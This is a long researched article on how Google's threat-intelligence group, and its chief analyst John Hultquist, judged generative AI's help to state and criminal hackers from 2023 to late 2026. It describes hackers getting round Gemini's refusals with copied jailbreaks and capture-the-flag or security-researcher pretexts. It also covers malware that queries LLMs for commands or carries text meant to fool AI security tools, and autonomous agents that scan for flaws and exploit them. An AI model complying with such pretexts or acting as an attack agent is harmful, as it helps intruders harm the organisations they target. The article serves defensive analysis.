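# John Hultquist on how much generative AI helps state hackers

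## Limited use, then productivity gains, 2023 to January 2025

John Hultquist is the chief analyst of Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers who work for governments or for profit. Since 2023 he has spoken publicly about how much generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, helps those hackers. His unit is well placed to judge because it can read some of what they type into Gemini, Google's chatbot. In 2023 he thought that many forecasts went further than the evidence supported. By 2026 he was saying that AI-driven exploitation, the use of AI to attack flaws in software, had arrived.

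Hultquist came to AI from the study of espionage. An old speaker biography, RSA Conference's *John Hultquist*, lists counterinsurgency work with the US Army and senior analyst posts in the US government. He then led the cyber espionage practice at iSIGHT Partners, which later became part of the security firm Mandiant. There, according to SecureWorld, his team uncovered Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. Google bought Mandiant in 2022, and GTIG now combines Mandiant's intelligence analysts with Google's older Threat Analysis Group. Hultquist also founded two security conferences, CYBERWARCON and SLEUTHCON, according to Google Cloud's *John Hultquist*. Sandworm is a useful baseline for judging what generative AI adds, because it shows that state hackers could already do serious damage without chatbots. Investigators blame the unit for the attack on Ukraine's power grid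 in December 2015, almost seven years before ChatGPT.

### What state hackers do, and four ways AI could help

State hackers, often called advanced persistent threat (APT) groups, mostly steal information and sometimes sabotage systems. GTIG divides their work into seven stages, which SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* lists in order. During reconnaissance, the hackers pick a target and learn who works there and what software it runs. They then prepare malicious code (weaponization) and get it to the target (delivery), often in an email written to fool a particular employee. During exploitation, the code takes advantage of a flaw and runs. Installation gives the hackers a lasting foothold, and command and control gives them a channel for directing it. The final stage, actions on objectives, is when they do what they came to do, such as copying a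 ministry's mail or shutting something down.

Much of state hacking is office work, such as reading about an organisation, translating documents, drafting messages and working out what error messages mean. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind Gemini and ChatGPT, helps with all of these tasks.

Uplift, the added ability an attacker gets from AI, comes in four kinds. Speed means finishing a known task sooner, and scale means reaching more targets with the same staff. Skill means that a weaker hacker can do what a better one already could. Novelty means doing something no attacker could do before. Speed and scale are only productivity gains. Skill is harder to classify, because a beginner who gets working malware from a chatbot gains a capability that other hackers have had for decades. A claim that AI gives hackers "no novel capabilities" can therefore be true of hackers as a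 whole even when AI has given some of them abilities they lacked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (2024) made a similar distinction, finding no novel capabilities yet but a "significant leap in speed, scale, and completeness".

Productivity gains can still be large. A hypothetical team might spend 20 hours on each target, 10 of them on research. With 600 working hours a month, it could attempt 30 targets, though some attempts may fail. If AI halves the research time, each target takes 15 hours and the team can attempt 40, a third more, without any new techniques. In general, if a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster, output rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), which here is 1 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.33. Even if the research took no time, output would only double, because each target would still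 need 10 hours of other work.

### Mandiant's survey of August 2023

Nine months after the release of ChatGPT, Mandiant published *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited* (Cantos, Riddell and Revelli, 2023), which reported that its analysts had seen limited use of AI in intrusions, mostly for social engineering, which means tricking people rather than machines. North Korean spies had used manipulated images to get past identity checks. Someone had used voice-changing technology against Israeli soldiers. The North Korean group APT43 had apparently logged on to public LLM tools, for a purpose that Mandiant could not determine. AI itself did not break into anything in any of the state cases. Criminals were also experimenting with doctored video and voice in payment scams and with LLM services sold in underground forums.

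Information operations, covert campaigns to influence opinion, had gone further in using generative AI. Since 2019 Mandiant had found many that used AI-generated faces as profile pictures for invented people, in campaigns aligned with Russia, China, Iran and several smaller states. A crude deepfake of President Zelensky announcing Ukraine's surrender had circulated in March 2022. DRAGONBRIDGE, a large pro-China campaign, had put out a news segment with an AI-generated presenter and spread AI images that portrayed American leaders negatively. The images drew little engagement. There was less evidence of AI-generated text. Cantos and colleagues had seen only one case of such a campaign even referring to LLMs, when DRAGONBRIDGE accounts accused ChatGPT of double standards towards China.

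The Mandiant analysts attribute the lead in images and video partly to their obvious use in disinformation. Their visibility probably contributes too. A fake face is posted publicly, sometimes with the generator's watermark still on it, while a phishing email polished by a chatbot looks like any other well-written email. The gap between the two kinds of activity in 2023 may therefore have been somewhat narrower than it appeared to Mandiant.

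Cantos and colleagues expected AI to help attackers with few resources, much as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike do. Professional security testers and hackers both use these ready-made toolkits. Cantos and colleagues also thought adoption might stay limited in the near term.

Hultquist commented on the study in ITPro's *Mandiant says generative AI will empower new breed of information operations*. He had "no doubt" that criminals and state actors would find value in the technology, and said some were already using it, so he was not predicting that AI would stay marginal. But he called many estimates of how they would use it "speculative and not grounded in observation", without naming the estimates. The same article reported a claim by the security company Darktrace that novel social engineering had risen 135% in the first two months of 2023 as attackers took up LLMs. It also described a demonstration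 in which Darktrace's own researchers had an AI agent pick a target on LinkedIn and write the phishing email. Hultquist was distinguishing between what such demonstrations show is possible and what spy services were actually doing, and what Mandiant had published that month justified the distinction.

His employer, Mandiant, took much the same public line in 2024. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told TechRadar in *Mandiant CEO* that AI was "just another tool in the toolbox" for good people and bad. Hultquist discussed how attackers might use AI to scale up their attacks, according to the programme's description of *How Will AI Impact Threat Intelligence?*, an undated interview for The Defender's Advantage Podcast from the RSA security conference.

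Microsoft reported in February 2024 that five state groups from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were using LLMs as "another productivity tool", and that neither it nor OpenAI had seen particularly novel AI-enabled techniques. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had closed the groups' accounts and said its models offered "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking.

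### What state hackers asked Gemini

On 29 January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, which drew on Google's own logs. The analysts matched groups they already tracked to activity on the Gemini web application, then reviewed the prompts, partly by hand and partly with an LLM. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research ran over the course of 2024 (*Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*). It covered hacking groups from more than 20 countries, but most of the detail concerned four of those countries.

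| Country | Hacking groups seen | Information-operation groups seen | What the hackers mostly asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | over 10 | 8 | Defence organisations and experts, published software flaws, phishing text, translation |
| China | over 20 | 3 | US targets, scripts, troubleshooting, moving deeper into a network after breaking in |
| North Korea | 9 | none listed | Target companies, code, avoiding detection, jobs and cover letters |
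| Russia | 3 | 4 | Rewriting public malware in another language, adding encryption, explaining code |

Iran had fewer groups than China but used Gemini more. One of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of Iranian hackers' use of Gemini. It researched individual policy and defence experts and had Gemini write and edit material for phishing campaigns, some of it tailored to an American defence organisation. But it spent most of its effort researching publicly known software flaws. APT42 also asked for help with training material on how offensive security teams can use AI, which suggests that it was thinking about the technology in general and not just for phishing.

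The Chinese groups' requests looked to GTIG like those of an IT administrator trying to save time. Several came from hackers who seemed to be inside a network already and stuck on the next step. They asked how to install a mail plug-in on every computer without anyone noticing, or how to find the machines that administrators used. This use came closest to the break-in itself, but the hackers were still asking for known techniques that a patient person could find in manuals and forums.

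North Korean groups used Gemini to research companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries, some of which the same group had already tried to hack. They also used it to write cover letters, look up average salaries and ask about jobs on LinkedIn. GTIG connected this to a scheme in which thousands of North Koreans take remote IT jobs at Western firms under false identities and send their wages home. Help with a cover letter, though not technically impressive, may be more useful than help with code to someone who has to pass as a fluent applicant in a foreign language.

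Russian hackers hardly appeared, and most of their requests were harmless. To explain their low use, GTIG suggested that they may have stayed off Western platforms to avoid surveillance, used Russian models or run models on their own machines, or preferred another Western chatbot.

Iran accounted for three quarters of the prompts from information operations, largely for translating, rewriting and titling articles. DRAGONBRIDGE made about three quarters of the Chinese requests, mostly for general research. GTIG noted that DRAGONBRIDGE had been making AI-generated videos since 2022 but that they had still not won it significantly more real viewers.

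### What Gemini refused

Hackers put little effort into getting round Gemini's safeguards. They copied "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, from public websites and added a line asking for ransomware or other malware. Others rephrased a refused request or simply sent it again. One group pasted in a public jailbreak and asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic, but gave up when Gemini refused. A Chinese group failed to get help taking apart a security product called Carbon Black. Requests for ways to phish Gmail users, steal data from Chrome or evade Google's account checks also failed, according to GTIG.

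Google Threat Intelligence Group also wrote that Gemini had given these users neither malware nor anything else likely to help "a successful malicious campaign". That is believable for attempts to abuse Google's products, which the passage is about, but it would be hard to reconcile with the other findings if it applied to all the activity. Gemini gave APT42 phishing material. It gave one North Korean group several versions of code for recording from a webcam, and another short pieces of code for checking whether a program is running inside a virtual machine, a check that malware uses to hide from analysts.

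Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, made a related objection to TechTarget. She agreed with GTIG's overall picture, but pointed out that hackers were easily getting code that is not itself malicious, such as code for reading a Windows computer's event logs remotely. A safeguard that looks for bad requests will allow most of these, because legitimate administrators make the same requests. Refusals therefore limited the most blatant help but left most of the productivity gain. Google also had an interest in how its safeguards looked. On the day of the report, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that defenders were "still ahead" for now, and called for policies to keep American AI companies in the lead. More than a year later, Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* described the same hackers as "largely unsuccessful" at getting past the guardrails,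 a slightly softer claim than the original.

### The conclusion, and whose it was

GTIG concluded that hackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". Of the four kinds of uplift, it found gains in speed and scale, some improvement in skill among less skilled hackers, and no novelty. GTIG described AI as a helpful framework for skilled hackers, comparing it to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, as Mandiant had in 2023. AI also helped less skilled hackers learn and build tools more quickly from existing techniques. GTIG expected its findings to change as models improved, and in November Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) wrote that attackers no longer used AI "just for productivity gains".

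Others who track hackers professionally saw the same thing in January. Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point told TechTarget that AI was making attackers more efficient, but that his team had not yet seen it create sophisticated or previously unseen malware. Lazzaro (2025) accepted the finding in the Fortune article *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks—yet*, but warned against taking comfort from it because hackers had only begun to experiment.

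The phrase "productivity gains" comes from GTIG, not Hultquist. GTIG signed the report collectively, without naming him, and Google's statements in the Fortune and TechTarget coverage come from GTIG as a group or from Walker. Hultquist probably agreed with the finding, since he was the unit's chief analyst and it fits what he said in 2023. But his own statements from this period support only the narrower claims that hackers' use of AI was real and limited, and that forecasts should rest on observation.

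### What a model provider can see

Google can read prompts to Gemini, but when APT43 visited other companies' chatbots, GTIG could only detect the visits and guess at their purpose from the group's past behaviour. The January report also covered just the Gemini web application, so it left out any hackers who reached the model through other software.

Even on its own service, a provider sees only the hackers it recognises. Microsoft's analysts gave OpenAI details of internet infrastructure they already associated with known groups, and OpenAI looked for matching accounts. GTIG likewise worked from technical signals about groups it was already tracking. A hacker who signs up through a connection with no link to earlier operations looks like any other customer. OpenAI admitted at the time that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse.

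This makes comparisons between countries shaky. The gap between three Russian groups and more than twenty Chinese ones could reflect how much each country's hackers wanted to use AI, how wary they were of American websites, or luck in identifying their accounts. In The Record's *Nation-state hackers using Gemini for malicious campaigns* in 2026, Hultquist said that countries' use of Gemini is difficult to compare and noted that North Korea and Iran had been early adopters.

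Analysts can see what hackers ask Gemini more easily than they can see the results. GTIG knew that a Chinese group had pasted in compiled code and asked Gemini to turn it back into readable form, but did not know why. A North Korean group kept asking for the webcam code, and GTIG inferred that the answers were frustrating it. Sometimes analysts can match a prompt to an earlier or later attack, as they did with the North Korean target lists. Usually they cannot tell whether the advice worked or how many hours it saved, so Gemini's logs could not have supplied the numbers for the hypothetical team above. The "productivity gains" were reasonably inferred from the kind of help requested rather than measured.

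All this tends to hide the most capable hackers. GTIG acknowledged as much in *AI-Powered Adversaries Require AI-Driven Defenses*, published in The Cipher Brief in late 2025. It wrote that attackers were unlikely to use mainstream public models to discover new software flaws or automate intrusions. That would leave Google with one less way to watch them do it. An absence of novel techniques in Gemini's logs is therefore weaker evidence about a well-funded spy service with its own models than about a group that pastes jailbreaks from the web. At least one check for 2023 and 2024 did not depend on catching anybody. OpenAI had asked outside security experts to test GPT-4 directly, and they found that it added little to what attackers could already do with public tools that used no AI.

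## AI-enabled malware and the first agents, 2025 to February 2026

Eight days after GTIG published its findings on Gemini, CyberScoop released a podcast interview with Hultquist about how state hackers use generative AI. Audible's *Google’s John Hultquist on how APTs are using generative AI* (2025) dates it to 6 February 2025. According to CyberScoop's description of the episode, Hultquist and the host, Greg Otto, discussed how AI-generated lures differ from human-written ones and the technical limits that less sophisticated hackers, "like those in North Korea", run into. They also discussed a roadmap for autonomous AI frameworks over the coming years. CyberScoop mentions the roadmap right after the need for better defensive systems, so it may have concerned defenders' tools as much as attackers'.

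Clumsy writing used to give many foreign hackers away. In Watson's *Google's John Hultquist warns cyber attackers are getting younger & faster* (July 2025), Hultquist recalled that his colleagues used to print out emails from early Chinese state hackers, full of spelling and grammar mistakes, and hang them up in the office. He said such hackers were now "incredibly sophisticated", and credited pressure from better defences rather than AI. A chatbot removes such mistakes for groups that still write badly in their target's language.

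Hackers who ask a chatbot for help also risk revealing too much. In 2025 the Iranian state group TEMP.Zagros, also known as MuddyWater, used Gemini for research as it moved from public tools to custom malware, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). When the group asked for help with one script, it pasted in the address of its control server and the script's encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

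Hultquist's warnings about automation went further in July than anything GTIG had published in January. He told Watson that his unit had seen malware that "calls out to AI to write its own commands", which makes it harder to detect because the commands keep changing. He also warned that AI could soon automate whole intrusions, from the break-in to the ransomware, at "machine speed". Defenders were already short of time against human attackers. Mandiant's figures at the time put the median time before an intruder was detected at 11 days, and often as little as six in ransomware cases. Hultquist could point to one encouraging case for defenders, in which Google had used an AI model to find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, while an attacker was preparing to use it.

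### Malware that asks a model for instructions

On 5 November 2025 GTIG announced that attackers had gone beyond using AI for productivity gains and were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". The new kind of malware sends a request to an LLM while running on the victim's computer and acts on the reply, whereas ordinary malware carries its instructions with it. Since the reply may differ each time, security software that looks for known pieces of code has less to recognise. GTIG named five malware families, not all of which worked this way.

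| Malware | Purpose | Role of AI | Status according to GTIG | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Copies documents and system information | An LLM writes the commands | Used in operations | APT28, Russian state hackers |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals software developers' login tokens | AI tools on the victim's computer look for more secrets | Used in operations | Not named |
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control | Contains text meant to get past AI security tools | Used in operations | Not named; the code is public |
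| PROMPTFLUX | Installs itself behind a decoy program | Gemini rewrites its code | Experimental | Unknown, with signs of a criminal author |
| PROMPTLOCK | Encrypts files for ransom | An LLM writes the scripts | Experimental | Academic researchers |

PROMPTSTEAL was the only one of the five that GTIG tied to a state. GTIG identified APT28 using it against Ukraine in June, and the Ukrainian authorities reported the same malware as LAMEHUG, so it is probably what Hultquist had in mind when he spoke to Watson. The malware was disguised as an image generator. While the victim used it, it sent prepared requests to Qwen, an open model on the sharing platform Hugging Face, ran the commands it received without checking them, and sent the results to the hackers. People had decided in advance what to steal, and the model only turned their requests into Windows commands. GTIG said this was the first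 time it had seen malware query an LLM in a live operation, but did not say what APT28 had obtained from its targets.

FRUITSHELL was also in use, but its text was meant to confuse other people's AI, and it did not need a model of its own. GTIG's evidence of malware using AI during real attacks was therefore limited to PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT.

Google found PROMPTFLUX by searching VirusTotal, a service that runs suspicious files through many antivirus products, for code that contacted Gemini. The malware's author seemed to be uploading new versions to see whether antivirus products would detect them, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). One version prompted Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour. But GTIG found unfinished features and a self-updating function that the author had switched off, and concluded that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's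 network or device.

NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* recounts that researchers at New York University wrote PROMPTLOCK as a demonstration, and that the security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat. PROMPTLOCK is therefore not evidence of what attackers were doing. GTIG labelled it a proof of concept but still listed it with the other malware.

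Google's wording varied. Sandra Joyce, the vice-president in charge of Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware, which fits the five families better than plain "deploying". The November report also described most state use of Gemini as Google had before, as a gain in productivity rather than a source of novel capabilities. For example, a suspected Chinese group used Gemini to navigate cloud systems it did not know well, which added to its skills without giving it a novel capability.

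Hackers had become a little better at getting around refusals. When Gemini declined to look for weaknesses in a compromised system, another Chinese group said it was playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a legitimate hacking competition, and got useful answers. It then began many of its other requests with the same claim.

### The argument over the samples

Several security specialists thought the discovery mattered little. Tony Gee of 3B Data Security called it "pretty minor" in an interview for O’Flaherty's *AI Autopsy* (2025), and cited the security researcher Marcus Hutchins on PROMPTFLUX. Hutchins had pointed out that the malware had no method of its own for evading antivirus software and prompted Gemini for one. Gemini could not supply one, so Gee thought the malware did not work. Rewriting the code might still have defeated products that recognise malware only by its exact text, but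 the author had not finished the function needed to do this.

The malware was also fairly easy to spot. Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 told O'Flaherty that more than half of the leading scanners on VirusTotal detected QUIETVAULT, and more than a third detected PROMPTLOCK. He found both figures reassuring, but the second is less so, because well over half of the scanners may have missed PROMPTLOCK even though it was a published demonstration.

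David Sancho of Trend Micro raised a more lasting problem, which is that malware that depends on somebody else's AI service stops working when the provider cuts it off, as Google had already done. An unexpected connection to Gemini also stands out on a network where nobody uses it. Sancho wrongly described all the samples as relying on Gemini. PROMPTSTEAL relied on Hugging Face, through access tokens that APT28 had probably stolen, so his point about dependence still applies. Unexpected traffic is a weaker clue in an office where everybody uses AI, and QUIETVAULT used AI tools that the victim had installed.

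Billy Leonard, a technical lead at GTIG, was worried about open models because hackers who download one might be able to turn its safeguards down, while Google can add safeguards to Gemini. He still told Axios that this "isn't 'the sky is falling'". The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that open models could match a new frontier model within four to eight months, according to CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle*.

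Hultquist conceded to O’Flaherty that most of the malware was experimental, but called it "a step forward from hypothetical" and said it would not be long before it was "simply practical". He and the critics agreed on more than the headlines suggested, since they were assessing the existing samples and he was assessing where the work was heading. The critics had the better case on the samples, except for PROMPTSTEAL, which a capable spy service had thought worth using in a war.

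Three months later, GTIG had seen little sign that the practical stage had arrived. Its new example was HONESTCUE, malware that requested code from Gemini to download and run a second malicious program. GTIG thought one person or a small group of modest ability was testing it, and did not link it to a state. HONESTCUE's requests looked harmless on their own, like many that Gemini had answered in 2024.

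### Gemini at every stage

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared on 12 February and covered the last quarter of 2025. State hackers were using Gemini at every stage of an attack, from choosing a target to getting the stolen data out. They had been doing so in November too, but GTIG now had better evidence of what they did after using Gemini. UNC6418, a group GTIG had not linked to any country, asked Gemini for particular people's email addresses and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of them, in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. The Chinese group Temp.HEX researched individuals in Pakistan and later went after similar targets there.

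The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or story that would get the target to reply. GTIG also described hackers using models to keep up a believable conversation over several messages to gain the victim's trust before sending malware. A person can do this without a model, but needs a good command of the language and a lot of time for each victim.

GTIG also saw growing interest in agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of steps, using tools, with little human direction. The Chinese group APT31 went furthest, telling Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out Hexstrike, a toolkit that lets an LLM operate security-testing software. It then had Gemini analyse possible weaknesses in specific American targets, including ways past the firewalls that protect websites, and write plans for testing them. People still chose the targets and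 set the task. GTIG described the result as automated intelligence gathering, reported no successful break-in, and disabled the group's accounts.

Another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. CyberScoop's article attributes this habit to North Koreans, but GTIG's report identifies the group as Chinese. UNC795 also tried to build an AI tool to inspect software code, probably to help with break-ins. Gemini refused its requests for capabilities that broke Google's rules.

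Criminals were buying AI services, some of which were less independent than advertised. Leonard had said in November that Gemini's safeguards were pushing many hackers towards unrestricted models sold underground. One such product, Xanthorox, was advertised as a private, custom-built AI. GTIG found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and wrote that attackers were struggling to develop models themselves. Google could shut down the Xanthorox accounts it found because the service used Gemini.

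### A new technique with an old result

GTIG wrote in February that it had not yet seen state hackers or information operations achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". This is compatible with its November reference to "novel AI-enabled malware". PROMPTSTEAL's technique was new, because malware had not been known to query a model for its commands during a live operation. But PROMPTSTEAL used it to copy documents off computers, which spies have done for decades, and APT28 could have written the necessary commands itself and stolen the same files.

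The February statement is also weaker than the one GTIG made in January 2025, when it denied seeing any novel capabilities. The newer statement would still be true if hackers had done something new, as long as the change was not fundamental. Recorded Future (2026), a security company without a chatbot of its own, came to a similar view using its own scale for the maturity of AI malware. It judged that most of the use it had observed was at an early stage and called 2025 "not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber operations".

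GTIG had seen an advertisement for an agent tool but no evidence that hackers had used autonomous agents in real attacks. But Anthropic had already reported in 2025 that Chinese state hackers used its model Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign.

### Why spies might gain less than criminals

"Nobody's got everything completely worked out," Hultquist told CyberScoop when the February report came out. He said states were still trying to find where in an attack AI helped more than it got in the way, and were still learning how to attack AI systems themselves. But he expected AI to have an effect "across the entire intrusion cycle". He told The Record that the early adopters, North Korea and Iran, had begun with social engineering, while Chinese groups stood out for developing a variety of agentic uses. The Chinese groups APT31 and UNC795 fit that description. The difference was one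 of emphasis, though, because Iran's APT42 had also tried to build an agent to search stolen personal data for the owner of a phone number or a person's travel patterns.

Hultquist thought that AI would, on average, help smaller criminal groups more than state hackers. He reasoned that agentic AI offers speed and scale, but that some spies may not want them if they make an operation easier to detect. Detection matters less to a ransomware gang, which will announce itself anyway when it demands money and only needs to finish before the victim can react. A spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for two years loses the remaining access if somebody notices in the first week.

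In February 2026 this argument rested mainly on incentives. GTIG had found criminals using AI to build phishing websites, but wrote that they had "not yet made breakthroughs in developing AI tooling". Hultquist had told Watson the previous summer that governments, particularly those of Russia and Iran, often leave criminals alone in return for hacking work. Such a government can benefit from criminals' easily detected tools without using them in its most delicate operations.

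Tests and incidents later in 2026 supported the claim about noise. In *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, the security company Tracebit gave AI agents a foothold in a replica of a company's cloud system and planted decoys there. The agents used a version of ARTEX, a framework in which a team of agents pursues a goal set by the attacker. They touched a decoy in all 59 runs, and with five of the six models tested, the median time to the first touch was under five minutes. Tracebit, which sells decoys, compared the models with one another and not with human intruders, so the test shows that agents are noisy but not how much noisier they are than people.

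Even a noisy attack can succeed. In an intrusion that Google investigated, an ARTEX agent left 240 entries in the victim's logs during one step, but Tracebit noted that somebody still had to pick them out from everything else that happened in that hour. Google also reported an attacker who took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and in one case only 15 minutes. Mandiant's median time to detection is 11 days, which is long enough for a spy who wants one set of files and does not mind being discovered later, though noise is a much bigger problem for a spy who intends to stay.

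It also applies only to what the AI does inside the victim's network. Researching a target or polishing an email creates no activity there for defenders to notice, and state hackers were using Gemini mostly for such work. Hultquist had said in July 2025 that AI-written commands make malware harder to detect. The two views are compatible because changing a program's code disguises its appearance, but a hurried search still reveals its behavior.

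Google reported in November 2026 that a China-linked group was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). This doesn't contradict Hultquist, who had said only that some spies might hold back from automation and had expected Chinese groups to be among those working on agents.

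## AI-built exploits and automated attacks, May to November 2026

On 11 May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that it had, for the first time, caught hackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to get into or control a system. The hackers were prominent criminals who had teamed up to plan a mass attack. Their exploit targeted a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. It let them skip the second step of the tool's login, such as entering a code sent to a phone, but they still needed a valid username and password.

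GTIG worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw, and wrote that it "may have prevented" the exploit's use. O'Brien (2026) stated more firmly in *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*, an Associated Press report, that Google had disrupted the operation before it caused any damage. Neither account describes a successful break-in.

GTIG had "high confidence" that a model had helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. Its evidence came from the script, which was laid out like a textbook example and full of explanatory notes, including a severity score that the model had made up. This is good evidence that an LLM wrote the code but weaker evidence that an LLM found the flaw, though the type of flaw offers some support. The tool's developer had written an exception into the login check that contradicted the purpose of the check. Conventional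 testing software looks for crashes and mishandled input, and it tends to miss such mistakes because the program runs as written. An LLM can notice the contradiction, but so can a careful person. GTIG did not think the criminals had used Gemini. Google told O'Brien that they were also unlikely to have used Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations.

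Hultquist told O'Brien, "The era of AI-driven vulnerability and exploitation is already here." Six months earlier, he had called AI-enabled malware only a step beyond the hypothetical. Google had found no evidence that a government was involved. Hultquist repeated his view that criminals have more to gain from speed than spies do, because extortionists are in a race with their victims.

The May case only weakly supports the argument about speed, because GTIG did not say how long the criminals took to find the flaw or how long they would have needed without AI. Using a zero-day was not new either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 that attackers exploited in 2025 in *Look What You Made Us Patch*. The criminals may have gained skill or saved time by using AI, but other hackers could already do what they were planning.

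### State hackers look for flaws

Hackers linked to China and North Korea were also using AI to study software flaws, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. One group, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a security expert and examine the software in internet routers. Other hackers tried an add-on for Anthropic's coding tool that contains records of more than 85,000 real flaws that a Chinese bug-reporting platform collected between 2010 and 2016. The records help a model read code more like an experienced researcher.

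The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws one after another and check whether sample exploits worked. GTIG thought this gave the group a bigger stock of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI, but did not connect any of them to a successful attack.

APT31 had used the Hexstrike toolkit to plan tests of American targets. A suspected Chinese group later went further, deploying Hexstrike and a similar tool, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike recorded its findings and used them to select the next scanning tool, while Strix searched for flaws and verified them. GTIG described this as discovery work with little human oversight and did not report a break-in.

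PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and then performs the taps and swipes that the model chooses. Gemini therefore makes more of the decisions than Qwen did in PROMPTSTEAL, which used Qwen only to turn prepared requests into commands. GTIG did not say who was behind PROMPTSPY. Google disabled the accounts and services the program relied on. Hackers linked to Russia used AI more simply, to add harmless code to the malware they sent to Ukrainian organisations. One program, LONGSTREAM, checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time, probably to look like an ordinary administrative script.

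Despite these examples, GTIG wrote that hackers most often used LLMs as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. Their requests were also becoming harder to see. The Chinese group UNC5673 used software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, which can hide one user's requests among many. GTIG's knowledge of state hackers' AI use may therefore have become less complete as that use grew.

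### A credential theft in under six hours

The next report from Google Threat Intelligence Group, published on 8 September, contained better evidence of speed. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) identifies the attacker as TeamPCP, a group that had been tampering with open-source software since March.

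The attacker supplied a prompt and a set of written instructions. AI agents then scanned the internet for weaknesses, fixed errors as they arose and kept changing the addresses their traffic came from. They collected thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations and people. The agents worked from the victim's cloud systems, so their traffic came from legitimate addresses. CyberInsider notes that this may have made the traffic harder to recognise as malicious. GTIG's researchers said the operation mattered for its speed and independence, since the techniques were already known. They did not say how long a similar theft would take human hackers, so the size of the speed gain is unknown.

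Hultquist said people could now assume that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that their operations had benefited, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. In 2023 he had criticised estimates that were "not grounded in observation", and by September 2026 he had far more observations to draw on. Network defenders can reasonably work on the assumption that all attackers use AI. The claim that attackers' operations have benefited is harder to support, because analysts can rarely tell whether a model's advice helped. Hultquist also expected criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to", and gave the six-hour theft as his example.

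State hackers had made less progress with agents. According to CyberInsider, GTIG saw a Chinese espionage group trying to build an agent that would observe a target, decide what to do next and scan its systems, but saw no finished version. Most other state activity resembled what GTIG had described since January 2025. For example, APT42 was still using Gemini to find email addresses and translate material for its lures. But ITPro reported a change by UNC6508, a Chinese group that hacked American medical facilities, which had hosted its own model on compromised cloud systems. AI companies cannot read the prompts sent to such a model.

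In September, GTIG also said it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system to discover zero-days and exploit them against real targets.

### exploit_agent

Ten weeks later, on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported an attack system that worked without a person directing each step. Aurora Blum, Kelli Vanderlee, Jess Xia and David Mainor wrote the report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Hultquist was not a co-author. Many headlines used the line "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived", which came from a statement Google issued with the report.

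The analysts had found a server that its operator had left exposed on the internet. It was running a system that Google calls exploit_agent, which was connected to several LLMs, some commercial and some running locally. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that when the makers of a popular web application released a security fix, exploit_agent compared the code before and after, identified the flaw it fixed and wrote an exploit for it. It then launched the exploit automatically, to catch websites that had not yet installed the fix.

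These were n-days, flaws that the software's maker has already disclosed and usually fixed. Riley writes that the November finding changed GTIG's September position that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks. But in CyberInsider's more specific account, the September statement was about zero-days, and exploit_agent does not contradict it because its information about each flaw came from the people who had fixed it.

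The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a network and installing web shells, which are small programs that let an attacker control a website remotely. One script removed web shells that rival attackers had left behind. The stolen data shows that the operator had broken into at least one system, but the operator could have done so with a guessed password rather than an AI-written exploit. Vanderlee, however, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that this was the first case GTIG had identified in which an attacker used LLMs to automate the whole sequence, from finding the flaw to gaining unauthorised access. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

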